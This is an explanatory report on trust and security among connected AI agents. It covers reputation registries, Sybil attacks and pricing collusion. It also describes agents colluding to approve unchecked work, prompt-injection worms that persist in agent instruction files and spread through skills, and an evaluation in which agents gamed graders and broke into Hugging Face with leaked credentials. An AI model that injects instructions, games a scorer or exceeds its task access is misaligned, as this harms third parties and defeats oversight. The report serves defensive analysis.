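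Instead of charging newcomers a fee, a community can make them "pay their dues", meaning that established members treat them badly at first. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this can sustain a lot of cooperation. In the bakery's game, a newcomer loses 2 from a month without any trade, which is more than the 1.11 needed. In practice, the purchasing agent might give an unknown carrier a €100 parcel before trusting it with €2,000 of vanilla.

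The "social cost" in the title is that honest newcomers face these dues too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large group whose members meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change names freely. An entry fee lets a community trust newcomers at once, but keeps out anyone who expects to earn less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also suggested free names that each person can get only once.

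### Relying on other customers' experience

The bakery may need a particular carrier only once, so its own memory won't help, and it has to learn from other customers. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this kind of cooperation in 1998. In their model, a helper gives up *c*, the other person gains *b*, and *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. The bakery's game fits this model with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3.

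A simple version of the argument assumes that everyone helps unless they know that their partner has cheated. An honest member then gets *b* − *c* on average. A cheater saves the cost and still gets *b* from partners who don't know its record:

```text
honest:   b − c
cheater:  (1 − q) × b
honesty pays better if  b − c > (1 − q) × b,  so  q > c/b
```

Here *q* must exceed 1/3, so the bakery and its fellow customers need to know a carrier's record more than a third of the time. The model assumes that the record is true and belongs to the right carrier. On an open network, an attacker can falsify a record or link it to the wrong carrier.

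### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or reputation. A dishonest freight company could create 200 fake customers that praise it and criticise its rivals. Each would have its own DID and sign its reviews with its own key, so every signature check would pass. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost.

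John Douceur explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why it is hard to stop one attacker from posing as many members of a network. Members see only each other's messages, and messages from 200 keys look much the same whether 200 companies or one computer sent them. The network can make all the identities solve a puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with enough computers will pass. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

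Something therefore has to make identities scarce, and each way of doing so has a cost:

| Approach | What limits false identities | Cost in openness | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Each identity ties up money, which a cheater forfeits | Keeps out people without spare cash, but not rich attackers | Low, since the holder can stay anonymous |
| Vetted issuer | An authority checks each applicant | Keeps out anyone the issuer can't or won't check | The issuer knows who is behind each identity |
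| Proof of a unique person | Each person gets one credential | Keeps out people who lack the required document or refuse a body scan | Enrolment may need sensitive data, though later use can reveal very little |

By the derivation above, a deposit must be worth at least 1.11 if every cheater loses it a month later, and twice as much if victims can prove only half of the cases. Somebody has to judge disputes, so a deposit system isn't free of central authority either. A deposit is fairer than a fee of the same size because an honest company gets its money back when it leaves.

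Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can be tied to a legal identity without making that identity public. It could, for example, reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. That isn't enough to stop a Sybil attack, because the same person could be responsible for 500 other agents. A service also has to recognise when the same person is behind two agents, perhaps through a pseudonym that stays fixed within that service. Even then, people can rent out their credentials, and a limit of one agent per person makes little sense for a freight company that runs 300.

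*AgentValve* (2026) describes another approach, which limits how much trust can flow into one part of a network. Suppose honest companies are willing to risk €500 in total on a fraudster and everyone he vouches for. If he creates a thousand more accounts and vouches for them, they all share the same €500. This approach needs no deposit or central issuer, but an honest newcomer has to find an existing member to vouch for it.

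For freight, a vetted issuer seems best, because carriers need licences anyway and a licence is hard to replace. No authority licenses small translation or currency services, so a deposit would suit them better.

### Reputation in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three parts:

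- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that lists its services, such as an A2A or MCP address.
- The Reputation Registry lets clients score an agent and label the score, for example as "uptime". They can link to a proof of payment or a completed task, but don't have to.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, for instance by someone who repeats the agent's work.

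Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. Reputation scores are tied to the agent's number, so they presumably transfer with the token, and a fraudster could buy a good reputation.

Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working Validation Registry on any of the three (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

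| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
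| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders or had incomplete records. A review without evidence may still be true, since the customer may not have attached a receipt. But x402, a protocol for paying through web requests, requires a specific kind of transfer for payments in the digital dollar USDC, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent one. The others couldn't have paid an agent that way during the study.

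Scores are also very cheap to manipulate. Suppose a freight agent has nine ratings with an average of 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. The registry accepts almost any number, so a single rating of 180 is enough:

```text
(9 × 80 + 180) / 10 = 90
```

The registry's only built-in protection stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, and an owner can get around that with a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one top rating, which costs $0.0027 on Base, would bring the median agent's score to 90. If the registry capped each rating at 100, the owner would need nine ratings, which would cost about 2.4 cents. The median agent had received $0.70 in payments, so manipulation is cheap compared with the money involved, but the sums are so small that serious fraudsters may not have bothered yet.

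The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it and flagged reviewers whose wallets had a common source. That is a reasonable clue, but an exchange or platform may fund wallets for many unrelated customers. In the largest groups, reviewers also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

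In Nowak and Sigmund's condition, *q* is the probability of knowing another agent's reputation. A purchasing agent may find a score for most carriers it looks up, but it knows their reputations only if the scores come from real customers, so *q* could be close to zero even on a network where every agent has a rating.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging feedback without filtering the reviewers, but leaves the filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues recommend building more protection into the standard by tying each review to a payment or a verified task, using a median instead of a mean, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. Proof of payment alone wouldn't stop a fraudster, who could pay his own agent €600 from another account and lose only the transaction fee.

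### Experiments with language models

The conditions so far assume that players work out their long-term interest correctly, which language models may not do. In an early experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to share with partners who had been generous to others, while GPT-4o agents largely failed to.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average. Agents could see the previous three rounds.

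The scores below measure payoffs, with 0 for everyone cheating and 1 for everyone cooperating. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the more successful models.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | New partner every round, whose past actions are visible | 0.32 | Not tested |
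| Extended reputation | As above, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | Agents can let a program with known rules decide for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition worked much better than reputation, even though every record in this experiment was true, with no Sybils, false reviews or name changes. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. Extended records didn't help either, although the difference between the two reputation scores is within the margins of error. Better registries may therefore achieve little unless models also get better at using them.

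Contracts had the highest average score, but the game enforced them automatically. The bakery can't rely on automatic enforcement over A2A, so it would need a payment provider to hold the money. The result is stronger evidence for building such payment systems than for trusting agents' promises.

Longer memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested seven open models in four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. With no history, the models mostly cheated. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see five rounds or fewer, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game it fell as the history got longer.

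| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 past rounds | Cooperation with 80 past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, shared fund | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, shared fund | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The likely reason is the weakness of the grim trigger. One bad round leads to retaliation, which goes into the history, and the model then reads a long list of reasons not to trust its partner. To test whether the length of the text was the cause, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. This also suggests that an attacker could win an agent's trust by planting false records of cooperation in its memory.

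Step-by-step reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds of history, in the game where it had the most trouble, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation to nearly 100% in three of the four games and considerably in the fourth. But a model that cooperates whatever happens is also easy to cheat, so this training might benefit the freight company more than the bakery.

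When one agent could see 2 past rounds and the other 80, the one with the longer memory cooperated less. The bakery could therefore lose a good relationship because of how the freight company set up its agent's memory. A short summary, such as "38 of 40 deliveries on time, both delays during a port strike", might work better than the full list, but Liu and colleagues leave summaries to future research.

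The results of these experiments may also depend on details of their design. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for this before drawing general conclusions. Its case study varies the agents' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format of the memory in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, while keeping the payoffs fixed. Liu and colleagues also used fairly small open models. Neither they nor Tewolde and colleagues tested agents with a real business to protect.

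### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Now suppose the two players are rival freight companies, and "cooperating" means keeping the price of a shipment at €900 instead of €600. If both keep the price high, each earns 2. If only one cuts its price, it earns 3 and the other, left without customers, loses 1. If both cut their prices, each earns 0. These are the same payoffs as before, so the high price can last if δ is at least 1/3, and the bakery then pays €300 more per shipment. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion that harms everyone else.

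*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this with language models that set prices. Two patient sellers (those with a high δ) charged about 22% more than the competitive benchmark, and their explanations emphasized avoiding price wars. Three sellers charged 36% more, but took longer to reach that level. The markup fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a seller that used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, because neither could interpret the other's pricing.

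*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached high prices without being told to collude, partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against a price cut. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices came close to the monopoly level in some set-ups and settled at the competitive level in others. In the competitive set-ups, agents received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices, which seems to have made it harder to coordinate on a high price.

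Supporters of identity systems can reply that the same records make collusion easier to detect. If every freight agent signs its quotes and has a known operator, a competition authority can compare prices across the market and knows whom to fine.

The reply is strongest for counting sellers. If two companies secretly run all five freight agents in a market, it may behave more like a market with two sellers, even though it looks competitive. The agents' DIDs alone wouldn't reveal this, but an authority that can connect each agent to its operator would notice it.

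Price records are harder to interpret. Two freight companies may raise their prices in the same week because they are colluding or because fuel costs more. If their agents never discussed prices, there is no agreement to find. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that authorities have the same difficulty with human executives, and therefore look at what companies do rather than what the executives were thinking. An agent's written reasoning could be further evidence, but under A2A it stays inside the company that runs the agent.

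Records can also help the colluding companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels struggle when members can cut their prices in secret. If all the freight companies' signed quotes went into a public log, each agent would know at once that a rival had charged the bakery €600, and could retaliate. The experiment with visible prices and summaries shows that this doesn't always happen, but the risk should still affect who has access. The reply works best for records that only investigators, not competitors, can read.

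After detecting collusion, operators still have to decide what to do with the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules required an agent to see the complete log of the work before approving it. The log was too long to send, but the agents earned rewards for approving the work anyway. Once a pair did this habitually, Cahyono changed one thing at a time to see the effect. The tests used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

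The habit continued after the reward stopped, even though the agents were told it had stopped. The pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Replacing one agent without restoring the reward ended the mutual approval, because the newcomer followed the rule. The old agent still approved 56% to 99% of the newcomer's work. When the reward continued, many of the new pairs returned to mutual approval. GPT-6-Luna behaved the same way when told that its partner was new, so recognising a particular partner doesn't explain why the habit lasted.

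Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but erasing only part of the memory left some collusion in eight of nine cases. The other reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When complete logs could be sent, the agents almost always rejected faulty work.

This was one artificial game, and Cahyono accepts that approving a summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule. The agents kept their full history in context, so an agent that retrieves only a few memories might behave differently. If the result holds for pricing agents, a company that discovers collusion would have to reset the whole memory, not just replace one agent or delete a few entries. The company should give investigators a copy first, because the memory may be the best evidence of what the agents did.

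## What can go wrong when many agents are connected

Two freight agents can keep prices high only if each can react to the other. Several other failures require more than one agent, and they can happen even when each company has tested its own agent and each protocol works as specified.

### Gaps between combined protocols

The vanilla order may use A2A between the two companies, MCP at the customs service and a DID for the carrier's licence. A program, often called a bridge, has to transfer information between these protocols.

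Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compare MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a research protocol whose agents write and share documents describing how they will communicate. The four have very different rules on trust and login, and the paper warns that combining them creates openings for confusion, downgrade and relay attacks. In the vanilla order, these could look like this:

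| Attack | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | One program assumes that another has made a check | The purchasing agent checks the freight agent's login, then trusts a cargo note that the freight agent copied from a database without checking it |
| Downgrade | Both sides settle for a weaker option | A fraudster claims that his software can't sign agent cards, so the purchasing agent accepts an unsigned one |
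| Relay | A genuine message arrives in the wrong context | The owner's "yes" to a €300 deposit reaches a payment tool without its order number and counts towards another order |

Anbiaee and colleagues inferred these attacks from the protocols' designs and tested none of them. As a remedy, they suggest that a bridge carry identity, capabilities and origin in one agreed form, tied to the exchange they came from. They also rate twelve risks within individual protocols as low, medium or high, based on the designs rather than on incidents. Some of those ratings are already out of date. For example, the researchers treat A2A agent cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 lets companies sign them.

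Their one experiment used two MCP servers, one honest and one hostile, that offered payment tools with the same name. A client program chose between them 100 times under each selection rule. When the client took the first tool on the list, it called the hostile server all 100 times if that server was listed first and never if the honest one was. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it called the hostile server 52 times. These results follow almost directly from the rules, so they don't measure how often real clients make the mistake. The experiment does show that MCP leaves the choice to the client, which could avoid the problem by tying each approved tool to a particular server.

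The evidence for confusion between protocols is somewhat better. *AgentRFC* (2026) used model checking, in which software explores the possible sequences of steps in a simplified model of a system and reports any that break a rule. It found 20 violations in five models of combined protocols. In the most important one, a prompt injection that arrives through MCP makes an agent delegate more over A2A than its original task allowed. For example, an instruction in a cargo note could make the freight agent hire an "inspection agent" and let it read all the bakery's records. The MCP result and the A2A request would both be valid, so checking either protocol alone would find nothing wrong.

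A violation in a model shows that the modelled rules permit a bad sequence, not that anyone has used it against a real product. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) links each formal check to the text of a specification and to tests of actual software to narrow that gap. It also notes that such a failure may not be the fault of any single MCP server. That could delay a repair, because each company can show that its own part worked. In the bakery's case, the limits on delegation would still help if the customs service enforced them.

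### How an instruction spreads

An injected instruction can tell an agent to pass the instruction on as well as to do something harmful. For example, hidden text in a freight quote could tell the purchasing agent to copy it into every request it sends to other carriers. Whether this stays a local problem depends on two numbers:

```text
R = k × p

k = number of agents that one infected agent contacts
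p = chance that a contacted agent follows the instruction and passes it on

10 × 0.15 = 1.5   each round of infections is larger than the last
10 × 0.08 = 0.8   each round is smaller, and the spread dies out
```

Suppose each infected agent infects R others on average. If R is 1.5, one infected agent leads to about eight new infections in the fifth round alone. If R is 0.8, it leads to an average of five infected agents in total, including itself. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses this formula from research on computer worms. *Mind Viruses* (2026) expresses the same threshold, R = 1, in terms of *p*, the chance that one interaction passes on an instruction. The instruction tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/*p* others, so seven contacts are enough if *p* is 0.15.

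The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and the same chance of infection, the contacts aren't already infected, each infection is independent of the others, and nobody cleans up infected agents. R is also only an average, so an outbreak can die out by chance. If each agent has ten contacts and a 15% chance of infecting each one, an outbreak that starts from one agent has about a 37% chance of dying out this way.

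The assumption that all agents have equal contacts is probably the least realistic of these. In the 12 runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which included the model Kimi-K2.6, 318 agents became infected. Of these, 53% infected no other agent, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of the transmissions. The top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. A network like this is safer than the average suggests if the infection starts at an agent that contacts few others, and much less safe if it reaches one that contacts many. R also fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained.

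An average can also hide a risk when there are different kinds of agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, for agents that write shared messages and more isolated agents that only use some of the results:

| One infected agent of this kind | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
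|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group, an infected agent causes fewer than one new infection on average (0.75 and 0.45), so a company that tested the groups separately would consider both safe. But the infection can also spread back and forth between the groups. The combined growth rate is 1.092, so new infections eventually rise by about 9% per round.

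*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold. Operators therefore have to estimate R for their own network and can't get it from a benchmark of single attacks.

### Tests of self-spreading attacks

In the early demonstrations, both from 2024, Morris II spread through simulated email assistants and Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between language models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) went further with an attack that spread between different agent frameworks through saved files, without any human action. It found that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, presumably because the agent takes in instructions as it reads.

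*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. It reports an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, which had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent loads a set of instruction files at the start of each session. The attack persuades the agent to add the attacker's text to one of these files. The agent then obeys the text after every restart and sends it to other agents in its group chats.

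Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of delivering the text and three harmful actions on five models, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the text on.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 56% |
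| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% |
| All five | 63% |

The infected agent could make three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation, which raised DeepSeek's success rate from 54% to 78%. In all 90 trials that tested whether the text stayed in the file, it was still there after five restarts.

The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used a downloadable skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) lasted 4.8 steps on average, compared with 3.0 for chains that used direct messages. Each model reworded the messages a little, so a "coordinator directive" could become a "peer suggestion", which the next agent was less likely to obey.

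If each agent contacts five others, these rates give an R of 4.2 for Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi. Kimi's figure may be too low, because an agent that refuses the harmful action can still pass the text on. Kimi passed it on in 55% of trials, which would make its R 2.75. The strongest written warnings in the agents' instructions reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models, which would still give an R of 1.85 with five contacts.

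Zhang and colleagues also project how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round, 95–97% of all agents would end up infected. If they cleaned half, 37–58% would. The five contacts are an assumption, and the tests ran on one computer with a simulated chat channel. Real channels have other traffic, and people who might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly.

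The test also left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a simulated marketplace run by Microsoft Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections that worked on GPT-4o and smaller models. A network of models as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have a much lower *p*.

Even a low *p* may not keep R below 1 on a forum where every agent reads every post. There, *k* is the number of agents minus one, so with 2,001 agents *p* would have to be below 0.05%. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, R would exceed 1 even for the most resistant model tested if such a forum had more than ten agents.

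That paper also describes harm that spreads without infecting other agents. Suppose a hijacked agent posts on a shared board that the port of Toamasina has closed. Other freight agents sensibly reroute their shipments, and agents that arrive later take the rerouting as confirmation. None of them has followed an injected instruction, so a defence that looks for hijacked agents would find only the one that wrote the post.

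### When many agents fail together

Agents can also fail together without passing anything to each other, if they depend on the same model, software library or registry. Suppose the bakery keeps a second carrier as a backup, and each carrier's agent is out of service on 1% of days:

```text
separate causes:      0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001   both fail one day in 10,000
one shared registry:                0.01     both fail one day in 100
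```

Each carrier is as reliable as before, but the backup no longer helps on the days the bakery needs it. If both carriers use the same model, an attacker's hidden instruction that fools one carrier's agent will probably fool the other's too.

The OpenClaw experiments show how a shared supplier can create this risk, even across different frameworks. A poisoned skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, was the most effective way to deliver the attack and succeeded in 82% of trials across all five models. It succeeded about half the time even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. Hermes Agent, a separate framework, can also install skills from ClawHub. Its security scanner blocked the original attacks every time, but versions adapted to avoid the scanner succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model.

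*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of an attack called ClawHavoc that involved more than 824 malicious skills, and Cisco's finding that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. The paper takes both figures from another survey, and a vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious. But the figures suggest that marketplaces are a problem in practice as well as in the laboratory.

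Common standards can make shared failures more likely, because a flaw in a protocol affects everyone who uses it. For example, attacks using poisoned tool descriptions worked about equally well in most of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. Popular packages also install MCP's software kits automatically, so a bug in a kit could reach companies that don't know they use the kit.

Supporters of common standards reasonably argue that they make unsafe agents easier to replace and flaws easier to fix. If the freight company's agent turns out to be unsafe, the bakery can switch to another A2A agent without paying for new integration code. With a private connection, it might keep using the faulty agent because switching would cost too much. Similarly, MCP's check on which authorisation server has replied protects every client and server that adopts it, whereas forty private connectors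 would each need a separate repair.

OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, which runs an agent's tools in a disposable container so that they can't change the agent's permanent files. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on, every attack in their experiment failed. They then examined 82 configuration files that OpenClaw users had published on GitHub, including 14 from active deployments, and found that none enabled the sandbox. Published files may not be typical, but these suggest that one unsafe default can leave thousands of agents exposed to the same attack. Changing that default could protect many of them at once.

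Common standards therefore seem easier to justify for message formats than for the software and services behind them. Two carriers can both use A2A while running different models and frameworks and appearing in different registries. The bakery can then replace either carrier, and a fault in one model won't necessarily affect both. This advantage largely disappears if every A2A agent depends on one library, or if companies are slow to install fixes, as they have been with internet routing.

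### The July attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI evaluation in which agents reached Hugging Face's systems is the best-documented case of unplanned coordination between agents. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

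Each agent was supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret value. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents that got them looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could use the same internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one agent created a folder there and wrote a request for help as the folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board.

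The agents soon developed ways to organise themselves:

| Method | How the agents used it | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Handles | Each agent chose a short name, often based on its task | A handle usually referred to the same agent, with some mix-ups |
| Mailboxes | An agent created a folder for messages to itself | At least two agents apparently had the idea independently, and others copied it |
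| Assignments | Coordinators divided up the work | One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active |
| HOLD and VETO | An agent asked others to wait, or blocked a planned change | Agents often complied, but one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto |
| Signatures | Agents posted public keys and signed important messages | At least 19 agents posted keys, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking it |

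The board also worked as a shared memory. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. That newcomer became the coordinator in the table. Some agents left behind small scripts to report on the scoring process after the agents' own runs had ended. The scripts couldn't help the agents that wrote them and might have made those agents fail their own tasks.

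The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint effort to cheat. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. By the afternoon, when a third agent ran its own code there, hundreds had joined in. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that were on the board at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers" and expected the results to be useful.

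This resembles the central hypothesis of *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, that a shared resource can expose otherwise separate agents to one agent's unusual behaviour, which the others then amplify. Here, the newcomers read the board, found it useful and added to it, so they didn't need a hidden instruction to spread anything.

A shared place to write was enough for the agents to coordinate. They didn't use A2A agent cards, DIDs or a registry to find each other, so the case doesn't show that identity or interoperability standards caused the coordination. The first signed message that METR found dates from 13 July, two days after the attack began, when one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. Fewer than 1% of the readable messages had signatures, and a signature proved only that the same keyholder had written earlier messages. Ready-made identities might have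 prevented some confusion, but the agents had already broken into Hugging Face without them.

The case is also weak evidence about how agents from different companies would behave. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. One researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. A bakery's agent and a freight company's agent would have less in common and different goals.

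METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI set the dates it covers and could remove non-public information. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, and left out others, such as how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR says this model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that METR can't rule out deliberate deception. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the explanations of particular agents' behaviour.

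### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Zhang and colleagues list it among the channels OpenClaw agents use to communicate. Unlike the board in OpenAI's evaluation, it is meant for agents to talk to each other, and its agents work for many different owners.

Suppose a hundred Moltbook accounts post that agents should hide their plans from people. This could have come about in several ways:

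- The agents may have written the posts themselves, perhaps after reading each other's.
- Their owners may have told them what to write, or a person may have posted through an agent's account.
- An intruder may have stolen the accounts' keys and posted under their names.

The posts would give us much evidence about how agents behave together only if the agents wrote them on their own initiative. When a person makes an agent say something alarming, the message comes from the person. Stolen keys are an ordinary website fault that could equally affect a social network for people.

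Readers can't distinguish between these explanations from the posts alone. METR could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and read those agents' reasoning. Readers of a public feed can do neither, so a dramatic thread on Moltbook is much weaker evidence of coordination than the records from OpenAI. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to how far an instruction could spread, because one person may run many agents and each agent may read only a few posts.

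## How people can trace, stop and govern connected agents

Readers of Moltbook usually can't find out who is behind a post. A company that loses money through an agent's mistake has a better chance of tracing the agent, because a payment leaves records with several companies. If each company kept its records and is willing to share them, the combined records can show which agent paid, and often why.

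### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose the freight company complains on 20 November that the bakery's €300 deposit hasn't arrived. The owner had given the purchasing agent permission to pay one freight deposit, but her instruction didn't name an account. An investigator who works back from the payment needs six records:

| Record | Who holds it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payment provider | €300 went to account 4471 on 17 November; the request has a signature from the purchasing agent's key |
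| Identity | Software company and the issuer of its credential | The key belongs to the software company that runs the purchasing agent |
| Delegation | Owner and payment provider | The agent may pay one freight deposit of up to €300 |
| Task | Software company and freight company, each with its own copy | The freight agent's quote asked for payment to account 2093 |
| Tool call | Software company and payment provider | The purchasing agent called the payment tool with account 4471 |
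| Memory entry | Software company | "The owner wants freight deposits sent to account 4471" |

The freight company gave the right account, but the purchasing agent used a different one, probably because of the memory entry. If the memory software recorded the purchasing agent as the entry's source, the entry doesn't show that the false instruction came from the supplier's price list. The software company would then have to search everything the agent read that day, and the supplier may have changed its price list since. The bank knows who owns account 4471, but will probably tell only the police or a court.

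The trail would break earlier if the purchasing agent had used the owner's password or a key it shared with other agents. Such shared or borrowed credentials are common, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

The delegation record also has to be detailed enough. The owner's instruction, for example, limited the amount but not the recipient. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank said the record should include the principal, the person who granted the authority, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, and whether the agent may delegate further. She considered the existing systems that governments could use strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but said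 that a way to confirm that a specific action is within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

Each company also keeps logs in its own format. If the freight agent had hired a third company's agent, the investigator might find three different names for the same job. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes such logs consistent. They cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations could see all communications between agents. A2A's Traceability extension adds common IDs to make logs consistent, but it doesn't protect them against tampering, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026).

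A company can make tampering detectable by putting a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one:

```text
entry 2 contains fingerprint(entry 1)
entry 3 contains fingerprint(entry 2)
```

If someone changes entry 1, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. The company could still rewrite the whole log, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the payment provider. Even then, the chain protects only what the company wrote down, and the company could have left out the memory entry.

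### Whose key, what cause and who is liable

The signature on the payment request identifies the key that signed it, but it doesn't show why the agent chose account 4471 or determine who should bear the loss.

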